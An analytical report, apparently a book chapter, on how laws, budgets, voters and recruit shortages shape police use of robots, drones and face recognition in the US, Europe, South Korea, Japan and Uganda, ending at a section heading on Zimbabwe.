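Citizens in the United States and Europe can vote out a government that uses machines against them and take the police to court, but neither power has stopped automation. In the United States, lawmakers have mostly kept a person in charge of machines that use force and left the police much freer to use machines for surveillance. The European Union has done more to limit surveillance.

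### The Dallas robot

On the night of 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot at police officers who were observing a protest in Dallas, killing five and wounding seven. Police cornered him in a building and exchanged gunfire with him for hours. After a negotiator failed to persuade him to surrender, the police chief asked his tactical team for a plan that would not endanger more officers. Police sent a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot carrying a pound of C-4 explosive to the other side of a wall from Johnson, and the explosion killed him (James, 2016, *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a briefing for Congress).

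This was apparently the first time American police had killed a suspect with a robot. They needed no special law. One expert James quotes argued that when the law lets police kill someone who is shooting at them, it allows almost any method. In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers, according to the Associated Press' *No Charges for Officers Involved In Death of Dallas Sniper* (2018).

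Another expert compared the robot to a sniper rifle, and the comparison is fair in this case because people chose the target, steered the machine and set off the charge, and any of them could have refused. Other experts worried about the longer term, because officers who can kill from safety have less reason to wait for a surrender, and police might come to use deadly force more often.

That has not happened so far, but not for lack of robots. The Defense Department gave American police 479 bomb-disposal robots between 2006 and 2014. Six years after Dallas, police had still rarely used robots to confront or kill anyone, according to the Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022).

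### San Francisco's reversal

A California law signed in September 2021 requires police to get approval from elected local officials for military-style equipment, including equipment they already own. San Francisco's police therefore needed the city's Board of Supervisors to approve their robot policy in a public vote. The police said they had no plans to arm the robots with guns, but wanted to be able to send one with explosives against a violent suspect when lives were at risk. The board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022. The police chief called deadly robots a "last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022).

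Dozens of people protested outside City Hall, and a week after the first vote the board unanimously banned deadly robots for the time being. In neighbouring Oakland, police had wanted to arm robots with shotguns, but settled for pepper spray after public opposition.

The Dallas police had the same kind of robot and did not need approval to use it. In California, the requirement to hold a vote was much of the reason for the ban, because it meant residents learned of the plan before anyone was killed. The ban is still in place. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* lists 17 remotely controlled robots, five of them broken, and rules out using any of them for deadly force. Officers may still use them to inspect suspicious devices or help to arrest someone. In June 2026 the supervisors approved continued use of the equipment by 11 votes to none, according to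 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026).

The same city has been much more permissive about surveillance. In March 2024 its voters passed a measure that made it easier for police to use drones and try out new surveillance technology. In October 2026 the police asked for permission to use drones for emergencies, investigations, training and "community outreach". Their draft policy barred random surveillance and the tracking of constitutionally protected activities such as peaceful protest. Opponents filled the hearing and one asked for a warrant requirement, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026). The police commissioners sent the policy to labour negotiations without a warrant requirement.

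### What the states forbid

In 2015 North Dakota became the first state to let police arm drones, though only with less-lethal weapons such as tear gas and rubber bullets. TheBlaze (2017) reported that five other states had banned armed drones for everybody, and that Maine and Virginia had banned them for police.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025) extended the state's rules to robots on the ground. It passed without a single vote against, and its main rules on force are these:

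- Police drones may not carry lethal weapons.
- Police may use a lethal weapon on a robot only by remote control, and only to deal with a dangerous object or to prevent an imminent risk of death or serious injury when an officer could legally use lethal force.
- Police may use less-lethal weapons on drones or robots only if a person controls the weapon remotely and it cannot activate autonomously.

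North Dakota law distinguishes remote operation from autonomy by requiring a person to decide to fire, and that person can refuse. But the law doesn't limit how many weapons one person may control, so a ruler could escape most of the loyalty constraint with a few dozen reliable operators. Its definition of a robot also covers only machines that work at least partly without real-time human control. A court might therefore decide that the rules on lethal weapons don't apply to a robot like the one in Dallas, which a person steered throughout.

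Ohio's new law is also stricter on force than on surveillance. It bans police drones with lethal weapons but requires a warrant for a drone search only when officers would need one to search in person, with several exceptions, according to Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026).

California came close to a much broader ban in 2024, when legislators passed a bill against making, selling or operating armed robots. Audacy, a radio company, reported that nobody voted against it, but that police groups opposed it at the last minute because it made no exception for them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in his *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024) that police sometimes need remotely operated robots to drive armed suspects out of buildings with less-lethal force.

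Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans across the country are realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. He works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns for such laws. His claim is too strong for North Dakota or Ohio, but many other states have no comparable rules. Since 2018, federal law has prohibited flying a drone with a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. That is a real obstacle, though the president appoints the agency's head.

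EFF argues that manufacturers' own policies currently restrain armed police drones more than legislation does. Its article, reposted by Homeland Security Newswire as *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, quotes Adam Bry, who runs Skydio, a large supplier of police drones. Bry called it "ultimately misguided" for a company to ban customers from uses it found distasteful. His remark shows how quickly a company can change its mind, but he was answering a question about the armed forces, so it does not show that Skydio would help a police department arm its drones.

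The American machines closest to a remote-controlled riot squad are in schools. Blad (2026) reported that eight schools in Florida and Georgia had agreed to test drones designed to stop gunmen, and that Deltona High School in Florida planned to install 39 for the 2026–27 school year. The company Campus Guardian Angel controls the drones from Austin, Texas, about 1,000 miles from Deltona. An operator first sounds a siren and tells the attacker to surrender, then uses pepper spray on him. If that fails, the operator can ram him with a drone at 50 or 60 miles an hour, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025).

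These drones would let a few people in one building hurt someone in another state, an arrangement that a ruler worried about defection would want. Nobody has proposed using them against protesters, and a school gunman is about the easiest target to justify.

### Drones as first responders

Police use drones far more often to observe. In a "drone as first responder" programme, a drone takes off from a rooftop or docking station when somebody calls 911 and sends video to officers before they arrive. By February 2026, more than 1,000 American police, fire and other emergency agencies had met a requirement for starting one, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, so most have not yet met it.

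Such a drone can save a patrol officer a trip if the video shows that nothing is wrong, which gives a department short of recruits a reason to want one. But it replaces the officer only in watching, and an officer still has to go when something is wrong.

Once a department has drones, it tends to find more uses for them. Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, started flying drones in 2019 to enforce its building and land-use rules. Investigators for the American Civil Liberties Union later found hundreds of warrantless searches over private yards, and the county now faces a lawsuit. CalMatters reports that police elsewhere in California want to use drones on everyday patrols as well as in emergencies.

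### The border and immigration raids

State laws generally cannot stop federal agents from doing their jobs, and Congress has placed few limits on the machines those agents use. Along the Mexican border, Customs and Border Protection has several hundred towers whose cameras and radar detect people and alert agents. The Department of Homeland Security has also announced plans for robot dogs to patrol the border and look for people crossing, though agents would still make the arrests.

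Federal agents have brought surveillance into cities as well. In June 2025 Customs and Border Protection flew large, unarmed Predator drones with cameras over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. The same year, immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a photograph of someone's face with government records, much like the app Israeli soldiers use in Hebron. No federal statute deals specifically with Mobile Fortify's use on the street.

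In July 2025 Congress approved roughly $170 billion for immigration and border enforcement, of which only about $6 billion was for border technology. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used its share to hire, and in January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security said the number of ICE officers and agents had more than doubled, from 10,000 to 22,000. That month federal agents shot and killed two American citizens, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, during an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. Like Xinjiang's police a decade earlier, ICE grew quickly while its surveillance improved.

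### Europe's ban on live face recognition

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists the uses of AI that the Act prohibits. Since February 2025 it has barred police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places. In practice, this mostly means software that checks the faces of passers-by against a list as they walk past. Police may use it only when strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

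- to find particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in certain serious crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police may look only for specific people, and a court or an independent authority has to approve each use beforehand. In an urgent case police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete what they collected. They may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based only on the software's output. The ban is complete in any country that has not passed its own law allowing police to use the exceptions.

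The amendments of 2026 left this ban in place but postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including software that searches recorded video for faces, until December 2027. Police in an EU country therefore need advance approval to identify a marcher live, but if they identify her from a recording the next morning, data protection law applies and the Act's safeguards do not yet. The gap matters because police in China and Russia have found recordings most useful after a protest, when they visited or arrested people at their own pace.

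Article 5 also does not address robots that use force. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights govern those, as they govern the use of force by human officers. The Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for national security, and a government that wanted to watch its opponents might define national security broadly.

Hungary tested Europe's limits on police technology in 2025. In March its parliament, in which Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party held a two-thirds majority, changed the law so that police could ban the Budapest Pride march and use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. On 28 June at least 100,000 people marched, and the police later said they would not punish the participants. The software could probably have identified many of the marchers, but fining 100,000 people before an election would have done the government serious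 political damage.

### Britain's vans

The AI Act does not apply in Britain, where police use live face recognition from vans. Cameras scan a street, software compares each face with a watch list that officers drew up for the occasion, and officers nearby decide whether to stop anyone it flags. London's police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests, or about one for every 3,000 faces.

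No dedicated statute authorised police to use live facial recognition, so they relied on their general powers, together with data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to send the vans. Police forces rewrote their policies and continued using it. In December 2025 the UK government opened a consultation on a dedicated law, and in January 2026, before the consultation had closed, ministers announced plans to increase the number of vans from 10 to 50.

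The court could make British police write better rules for using the vans, but it had no law like Article 5 to enforce, so police do not need a judge's approval for each deployment. Every van still needs a team of officers beside it to make the arrests, so in London the software helps the police find people but replaces few officers.

The law on watching, deciding and using force differs from place to place. American states often bar lethal drones but leave police considerable freedom to watch. The EU restricts one kind of watching and has no special rule for robotic force, while Britain had no special statute for either in early 2026. Rules on deciding are more alike, since they usually require a person to act on what the software finds. That requirement offers little protection if the person simply accepts the software's result. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*,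 notes that American police have already arrested the wrong people because of face recognition matches.

### Does police AI make a democracy less democratic?

Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that automated policing pushes even democracies towards authoritarian rule, a process he calls authoritarian drift. Much of his argument is that machines loosen the loyalty constraint. At the extreme, one person controlling an automated force could dominate an area without human allies. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, an opposition party spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked, "Aren't you ashamed of yourself?" The soldier backed down, which a robot would not have done.

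He adds that cheap surveillance makes opponents easier to find and protests harder to organise. If cameras can catch almost everybody committing some minor offence, such as jaywalking, officials can single out their critics for arrest. An automated system also has fewer staff who might tell a journalist about abuses.

The mechanism is plausible, but Tokson has little evidence that it has gone far anywhere. He mentions Chinese robots that knock suspects over or fire nets, but police probably don't use them much outside exhibitions. He describes a force that needs hardly any people, but that is a future stage of automation, and the American robots he lists mostly carry cameras.

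He also proposes remedies that would need the support of judges and local politicians. Courts would assume from the start that police will use a new system widely and aggressively. Robots could never use deadly force to protect themselves, since they are property, and a person would normally have to direct any deadly force used to protect someone else. Civilian boards could decide which crimes AI systems may police.

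Courts, budgets, unions and voters already slow the drift, though they do not always pull in the same direction.

Courts have stopped some programmes outright. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police, who had filmed much of the city from planes to trace people's movements after a crime. But courts often only require the government to get a law passed first. In 2020 France's highest administrative court twice barred the Paris police from using drones for surveillance, the second time at protests, because no law allowed it. Parliament passed one in December 2021.

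Budgets limit police use of robots that do little. New York's police tried a 400-pound patrol robot in the Times Square subway station, with officers escorting it, and withdrew it within months. But a tight city budget does not always stop police from acquiring machines, since donors paid for Baltimore's planes and California's police got some of their equipment free from the armed forces.

Police unions have an interest in protecting jobs, so they are likely to oppose machines that replace officers. They have less reason to object to machines that keep officers out of danger, and the police groups that lobbied against California's bill wanted to keep that option. Unions may therefore push automation towards assisting officers, including by using force.

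Voters can change their minds about police robots. New York's police gave up a robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry, and two years later a new mayor, a former police captain, brought robot dogs back. Most people also dislike crime more than they dislike cameras. They are more likely to resist a robot with a bomb than a drone that finds a stolen car, which is probably why machines that use force have met more political opposition than machines that watch.

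Sania and colleagues studied six cases, including Britain's vans and the number-plate readers that Flock Safety supplies to American police. They found that a fragmented system can help authoritarian practices too, because responsibility is spread so widely that nobody answers for the whole. But fragmentation also protects Americans, since a president cannot simply order 18,000 police agencies to use their machines for a new purpose. He could more easily use federal agencies, or a company whose systems many local agencies share.

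### What an emergency would change

Several of these rules have emergency exceptions. North Dakota lets police use drones and robots for surveillance without the usual limits when they reasonably suspect an imminent danger to life, and the EU lets police act first and request approval within 24 hours. Both exceptions are sensible for a kidnapping, but a government that declared every large protest an imminent danger could use them much more often, and courts would review that use only afterward.

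The Insurrection Act lets an American president send troops to enforce the law at home in some circumstances, and state bans on armed police drones were not written to cover soldiers. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while a lawsuit continued. He had relied on a different law, so the decision does not settle whether courts would allow a deployment under the Insurrection Act.

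A compliant legislature would matter more than an emergency, because it could change the rules permanently. A simple majority in the British Parliament could legalise almost any police machine. San Francisco's supervisors could vote to drop their ban on deadly robots, subject to the mayor's veto. The EU ban is harder to remove, because no single national parliament can repeal it. But a determined government could ignore it for years while the case went through the courts, as Hungary's might have done.

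Practical restraints are the most likely to survive a change in the law. San Francisco's police own no armed aircraft or vehicles, so even if the city repealed every rule, they would still have to buy the machines and train people to use them. If a weapon cannot fire without an operator, as North Dakota requires, a ruler would need new hardware or software to do without the operator. Enforcers could also still refuse orders, as long as the government needed them.

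This makes surveillance drones more important than they look. A city with drones on its rooftops, trained pilots and a control room has done most of the preparation for a remotely operated force. Adding tear gas would take much less time than building such a network from nothing. A ban on armed drones therefore protects people less in a city that already has a hundred unarmed ones, and American police departments are acquiring unarmed drones quickly.

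## South Korea and Japan: shrinking populations and too few recruits

A shortage of recruits might push a rich democracy to automate policing even where laws and voters hold it back. If so, this should happen early in South Korea and Japan, because both have ageing populations, struggle to fill uniformed jobs, and make industrial robots and use them heavily in their own factories.

### How ageing brought robots into factories

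Manufacturing offers good evidence for the claim. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. The period runs into the future because a robot lasts about 12 years, so buyers have to look ahead. The two economists then estimated this relationship:

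yearly increase in robots per 1,000 industrial workers = β × ageing + effects of region, income, population, schooling and the starting age mix

The estimate of β is about 0.73, with a standard error of 0.22. Germany's ratio rises by roughly 20 percentage points more than America's, which implies 0.15 more robots per 1,000 workers each year, or about three over the whole period. That is half of the actual gap between the two countries. Ageing alone explains about 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption between countries.

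Robots might also affect ageing, for example if countries with many factory jobs attract young migrants. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, since parents in the 1950s did not decide how many children to have based on the robots of the 1990s. The estimate barely changed, at 0.78.

Their explanation is that younger and middle-aged people do most manual factory work, so when these workers become scarce, their wages rise and firms buy machines instead. But in this model a firm automates a task only if a machine can already do it. The effect was stronger in industries where robots could do more of the work, and the economists found no similar effect on tools or computers that help workers without replacing them.

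That is a good reason to doubt that the result applies to police. No robot on sale can hold a line against a crowd, so higher riot police costs do not make a robot the cheaper choice. Police forces are also small. South Korea has about 130,000 officers, and a government that wants a few thousand more can outbid other employers, which a country's whole manufacturing sector cannot do. Acemoglu and Restrepo also excluded several of the states that matter most here: Japan and Russia because the way robots were counted there changed, and Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE because they had few robots and many migrants.

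### South Korea's army and its sentry guns

South Korea's armed forces are shrinking quickly. The number of men eligible for service fell from 332,000 in 2019 to 257,000 in 2022, and the defence ministry projects 120,000 for 2043, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry seeks to fill 60% of ranks with career soldiers*. Yi's *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (2026) puts the forces at about 450,000, a level they reached years earlier than forecast in 2023. They could fall below 400,000 by 2038. South Korea repealed its legal target of 500,000 troops in 2023, and in October 2026 legislators were again arguing about whether to conscript women, according to Park's *Should women serve?* (2026).

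By 2040, South Korea's defense ministry plans to raise the share of career soldiers from 40 to 63 percent, use more civilians and reservists, and expand its fleet of drones and other uncrewed systems about thirtyfold. The army is trying to automate maintenance and logistics, and in July 2026 the navy tested a humanoid robot as a ship's helmsman (Gökce (2026), in *South Korean president calls for 'smart' military amid low birth rate*).

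South Korea began experimenting with robot guards much earlier. In 2010 the army tried out the SGR-A1, a sentry gun made by Samsung Techwin, at a post in the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea. The gun used cameras and heat sensors to detect and track people, and could demand a password through a loudspeaker. Accounts differed on whether it could fire on its own. The company said it could not fire unless a soldier in a control room made the decision.

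Another Korean company, DoDaam, built a larger gun, the Super aEgis II, which could originally fire without a human operator. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that customers had asked for safeguards, so an operator had to enter a password before the gun could fire. The BBC also reported that the gun guarded air bases in the UAE and the royal palace in Abu Dhabi.

The Korean border is one of the easiest places to use such a gun, since almost nobody has an innocent reason to be there. But even there, surveillance still depends on soldiers responding well. On New Year's Day 2022 a man climbed the fence into the North. Cameras recorded him and a sensor set off an alarm, but the soldiers who went to check found nothing wrong.

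### The end of conscripted riot police

The army's shortage of men also affected the police because both drew on the same conscripts. From 1982, young men could do their military service as police. They patrolled streets, managed protests, and guarded the National Assembly and embassies, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Final Joint Discharge Ceremony for Police Cadets*. According to Seohoi Stephanie Park's *Moon Jae-in Vows to Dismantle Police Conscript Force*, students who marched in 2016 and 2017 to remove President Park Geun-hye could easily find an acquaintance blocking their way. Such ties made conscripts a poor riot force for a government that feared defection.

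Park's successor, Moon Jae-in, promised to replace about 26,000 conscripted police with professionals by 2023, and the last conscripts left that spring. *Prime minister says the government is considering reviving the conscripted police system* attributes the change to the army's need for men, but poor conditions and abuses in the force also contributed. They had led the national human rights commission to urge abolition in 2011, and Park's government had announced a phase-out in 2016, according to an editorial, *Prudence needed to revive conscripted police*. When a series of violent crimes led the government to consider bringing the system back in 2023, Korea Pro's *South Korea's auxiliary police force* (2023) judged a lasting revival "highly improbable", and the system was not revived.

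Professionals did not fully replace the conscripts. South Korea had 247 riot units in 2019 and 138 in early 2026, with about 80 officers each. The police commissioned Kim Yeon-soo, a criminologist at Dongguk University, to study how many they needed. Segye Ilbo's *투입 현장 느는데… 기동대, 인력난 ‘비상’* (2026) reports that he estimated a need for about 150 units in normal times, 205 on the busiest tenth of days and 222 on the busiest twentieth. When 222 are needed, the shortfall is 84 units, or roughly 6,700 officers. Commanders fill it by borrowing officers from elsewhere, including local police stations.

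The police nevertheless kept cutting their riot force, moving about 1,000 officers to other work in the first half of 2026 and planning to move another 881 in the second half (Segye Ilbo). They wanted more investigators because the government was abolishing the prosecution office, which would leave the police with more cases to complete.

To manage with fewer riot officers, South Korea's police are policing protests less heavily. Under a plan announced in January 2026, they grade each protest from one to four by risk, send as few riot officers as possible, and make the organisers responsible for order. 이 reports in *집회에 기동대 집중 배치 사라진다…경찰 집회 대응 패러다임 TF 출범* that violent or illegal protests fell from an average of 59 a year in 2008–2016 to 25 a year in 2017–2025, and that the police cite this fall as a reason for the change. Kim's figures suggest the police may have cut too far.

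In the formula from the first section, South Korea responded to a smaller force by lowering N, the number of enforcers the job needs, instead of raising M, the number whose work machines can do. An elected government can do this because a large peaceful protest does not threaten to end the political system. A dictator who sent fewer police to protests would take a much bigger risk.

Korean police have robots, but they are a minor part of the response. Cities and companies have tested small wheeled machines that patrol parks and streets, record video and let people call for help. The car-parts maker HL Mando has tried one called Goalie around Seoul. Such a robot could take over part of a night patrol, but it would not help on the days when Kim found the police 84 units short.

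### Fewer applicants in Japan

The number of applicants to the Japanese police has fallen by more than two-thirds since 2010. The table uses figures from Jiji Press, in *La police japonaise assouplit ses règles de recrutement*, and from VietNamNet's *Học viện Cảnh sát nới lỏng quy định*, which relays The Japan Times. The third row is the first divided by the second.

| | 2010 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
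| Applicants | 137,000 | 93,000 | 43,000 |
| Applicants per successful candidate | 9.5 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| Successful candidates | about 14,400 | about 15,200 | about 12,300 |
| Share who declined the job | no figure | 27.5 percent | 38 percent |

If these figures cover the same exams, about 11,000 people accepted police jobs in 2015 and 7,600 in 2024. So recruitment fell by only about a third, even though applications fell by more than half, because the police became less selective.

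Population decline explains only part of the shortage of recruits. An official at Japan's police agency told Jiji Press that applications were falling faster than the population. In the agency's survey of officers under 30, about 40 percent called the police academies too strict. The agency's emergency plan is mostly meant to make the job more attractive. It would relax rules on smartphones, haircuts and nights away, improve housing, hold exams more often, and let experienced people from other careers start above the lowest rank.

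Japan's police are closing and merging more and more *koban*, the small neighbourhood police boxes where residents can ask for directions or report a crime, because they are short of staff (Ziegler 2026, *Japans Polizei schließt immer mehr kleine Dienststellen wegen Personalmangels*). In Tokyo some now close at night, a senior police official said in Japan Today's *The job involves overnight duty*. The Tokyo force is 3,060 officers short this year (Ziegler 2026), or about 7 percent of its roughly 43,000 positions.

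Japanese police use drones and robots for narrow purposes. In 2015, after a man landed a drone carrying slightly radioactive sand on the roof of the prime minister's office, the Tokyo police formed a squad that catches suspicious drones in a net hung from a larger drone.

If Japan automates internal security early, it may start with private guards in office lobbies. Japan has more than half a million private guards, roughly twice its number of police officers, and nearly half are 60 or older. The security company Secom sells a robot, Cocobo, that patrols buildings on set routes and can warn intruders with sounds, lights and smoke. Narita airport has used an earlier Secom model since 2019. Security companies are more like the manufacturers in Acemoglu and Restrepo's study than police forces are. They have to make a profit, their workers are scarce, and a robot can already do one part of the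 job, patrolling empty corridors at night.

### What governments do before they buy robots

Police forces with large shortages do not consistently use more machines:

| Place | Shortage of officers | Notable police machines |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 23 percent (2025) | Cameras with face recognition |
| United States | about 9 percent on average (2024) | Drones that answer emergency calls |
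| Tokyo | about 7 percent (2026) | Few |
| South Korea | under 1 percent (February 2026) | Patrol robots on trial |
| England and Wales | record number of officers in 2024 | Face recognition vans |

The American figure comes from a survey by the International Association of Chiefs of Police, and the Korean one from 아시아투데이's *지구대·파출소 1513명 ‘구멍’…조직 개편에도 현장은 결원*. The rows are not fully comparable, because each government decides how many posts to authorise. England and Wales reached almost 148,000 officers after a drive to recruit 20,000, but in 2025 London's police announced that they would lose about 1,700 officers and staff for lack of money. London's police are expanding their use of vans while short of money more than of applicants.

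American police may be buying drones partly because they lack officers, but willing suppliers and lenient surveillance laws probably matter too.

Most governments try cheaper or more familiar remedies first:

- **Pay and conditions.** Some American cities offer experienced officers tens of thousands of dollars to switch forces, and Japan is improving police housing.
- **Lower entry requirements.** In 2025 New York's police cut the college credits they require from 60 to 24.
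- **Different recruits.** Illinois has allowed some non-citizens to become police officers since 2024. The Gulf monarchies have hired foreigners for decades.
- **More recruits.** South Korea raised its police intake from 4,800 to 6,400 a year (김 and 이, in *남녀 구분 없이 경찰 체력시험*).
- **Fewer posts.** South Korea has grouped neighbouring police stations since 2023 and concentrated officers in the busiest. That left 408 small posts with an average of 1.4 officers, and 84 percent of those officers are 50 or older (Seoul Shinmun).

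These remedies have limits. Police opened a post in Gunpo, near Seoul, after a serial killer abducted a student nearby. When they planned to downgrade it, about 3,000 residents signed a petition, and in March 2026 the post got its own patrols back. Hiring does not always solve the problem either. The number of authorised police positions in South Korea grew by about 10 percent in ten years, but the number of officers on leave, mostly for childcare or illness, more than tripled (채 (2026), in *경찰 업무는 느는데 휴직 10년 새 3배 ↑… 치안공백 ‘빨간불’*).

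South Korea and Japan therefore suggest that a shortage of recruits is not enough to bring robots into policing. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if a robot could do a riot officer's job, because neither country has had the option of using one.

### Ageing autocracies

An ageing dictatorship would have fewer legal obstacles to automation. People in Xinjiang could not have collected 3,000 signatures to change where police officers were stationed. But weak limits on a government speed up automation only if it is also short of recruits, and China is not yet short of them. About 3.7 million people qualified to take the national civil service exam in late 2025, for some 38,000 jobs. With that many people looking for secure work, the Chinese police can easily find recruits if they can pay them.

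This will change between 2034 and 2041, when the number of people turning 18 in China will halve because births fell from about 17.9 million in 2016 to 9 million in 2023. By then, Chinese police will have had more than a decade of practice with robots.

Russia's population follows a different pattern. Births fell from about 2.5 million in 1987 to 1.2 million in 1999, so unusually few Russians are now the age of young police officers, and the police must compete with the army for them. Births then recovered to about 1.9 million in 2014, so more young Russians will reach recruiting age in the early 2030s, and the police shortage may ease before good robots arrive.

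A shortage of young people also helps a dictator in one way, because protesters, like police recruits, tend to be young. An older China might need fewer enforcers, which would offset some of the shortage of recruits. This would probably not hold in a crisis over pensions, which could bring older people into the streets.

Autocracies can also find enforcers in ways that a democracy would struggle to copy. They can extend conscription, enlist party members or pay informers, and Russia and Iran have already enlarged their forces in similar ways. Such recruits may be less loyal, as with Russia's militias. A ruler who depended on them would have to worry about mutiny, and so would have a stronger reason to want machines than the police chief in Tokyo, whose concern is unstaffed *koban*.

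A ruler who wants to automate internal security would not need to invent the machines himself. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries that age quickly develop and export more automation technology. South Korea, whose own army was running short of young men, supplied the sentry guns at the palace in Abu Dhabi.

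## Poorer autocracies: buying police technology from abroad

Abu Dhabi could easily afford its Korean sentry guns, but most autocracies are far poorer and make few machines of their own. They have to import police technology and often have to borrow to pay for it. They have bought many police cameras, mostly from China, and some have bought armed drones. Robots that could replace police officers are much harder for them to buy.

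### What a safe city contract includes

A "safe city" contract covers a whole surveillance system. The seller, usually a Chinese company such as Huawei, installs thousands of cameras that can recognise faces and number plates, according to the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre. A data network carries the pictures to a command centre, where police watch them and search them with software. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, describes packages that also include training and technical help.

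Few buyers could pay for surveillance technology from their own budgets, so Chinese banks lend them the money, typically at low interest, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). Borrowers must spend the loans on Chinese technology and services, so they will also depend on Chinese suppliers for spare parts. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that an institute's study of eleven African countries, including Uganda and Zimbabwe, found that they had spent at least $2 billion on the technology, of which Nigeria spent over $470 million.

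Some loans cover maintenance too, but dust, power cuts and broken cables go on long after a loan has run out.

### Uganda's cameras

Yoweri Museveni, Uganda's president since 1986, pushed for a national camera network after a series of murders of prominent officials. In 2019 his government bought $126 million of equipment from Huawei, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2023). It borrowed $104 million for the purchase from Standard Chartered, a British bank, so buyers of Chinese equipment do not always need a Chinese loan. Daily Monitor's *Mega CCTV project called into question* puts the first phase at 3,233 cameras in and around Kampala, the capital, and the second at 2,446 in other cities and towns and on highways.

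The government uses the system for political purposes as well as to fight crime. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan officials spy on the opposition politician Bobi Wine, and that police then arrested him and dozens of his supporters. Huawei rejected the allegations, according to BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). In November 2020 security forces killed more than 50 people during protests over another of Wine's arrests, and police said they had used the cameras to trace suspects afterwards. As in Iran, the technology helped identify people who had taken part, while the shooting was still done by people.

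By then the cameras may already have been deteriorating. In March 2022 a press report claimed that four in ten were not working. Nile Post's *CCTV cameras are working well, police dismisses malfunctioning reports* (2022) reports that police called this false and said they had installed 5,709 since 2018. A year later a parliamentary committee complained of "massive malfunction" and blamed the quality of the cameras the government had ordered. Repairing the system and filling its gaps would cost 187 billion shillings, or about $50 million at the 2026 exchange rate.

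An anonymous source told Daily Monitor that installers had never laid some of the planned fibre-optic cables and that nobody had repaired damaged ones. The source also said that Kampala's cameras lacked the memory cards needed to keep recording during a power cut, and that one police region had a single network technician for more than 600 kilometres of cable. According to the source, officers avoided the camera department, where senior staff allegedly kept their subordinates' allowances, and some hid their qualifications so they would not be posted there.

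The government disputes how badly Uganda's national CCTV system is working. UBC's *Uganda Police Seeks $62M for Phase III of National CCTV Expansion* (2025) reports that a minister told Parliament in March 2025 that the first two phases were working at 85 to 95 percent efficiency. He was there to discuss another $62 million for a third phase, so he had reason to make the first two look good. In June 2026 unnamed sources told the Nile Post that many cameras were out of order for lack of maintenance.

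Museveni wrote in a May 2026 letter that Huawei had passed maintenance of the CCTV cameras to a Ugandan firm after Western sanctions in 2019 (Nile Post, *Museveni Kicks Out Top Internal Affairs Officials Over CCTV Corruption*, 2026). The finance ministry released 31 billion shillings (about $8 million) for the work, he said, but the firm received nothing because officials demanded bribes first. He put three senior officials on forced leave while investigators looked into the claims.

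The network has some use. Police said in June 2026 that they had recovered 193 of 247 stolen vehicles, and credited the cameras and a newer tracking system, according to allAfrica's *More Than 2,300 Arrested As Kampala Crime Fears Trigger Major Security Crackdown*. They did not say how many they recovered before they had the technology. The 2,300 arrests in the headline came from two weeks of operations by police and other security agencies.

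### A Russian system on Chinese cameras

The newer tracking system shows how a government can buy surveillance without spending its own money. In 2021 Uganda hired a Russian company, Joint Stock Company Global Security, to fit every vehicle with a trackable number plate. Motorists pay 714,300 shillings (about $190) for the plates, and the company was to receive 80 percent of the project's revenue, including fines. In its projections, the company assumed that each motorist would commit at least four traffic offences a year.

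By October 2026 drivers had been paying for the digital plates for years. The company had installed none of the 350 cameras it had promised and was relying on the police's Huawei cameras, Nile Post's *Uganda* reports. Legislators heard that the system could trace a stolen vehicle only within four days of a theft report, and that the project's cost had risen from $123 million to $257 million. Eagle Online's *Attorney General tears apart Shs3.6tn digital plate deal* (2026) reports that the attorney general told them that month that the contract contradicted Ugandan law and did not bind the government.

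### Zimbabwe's plans

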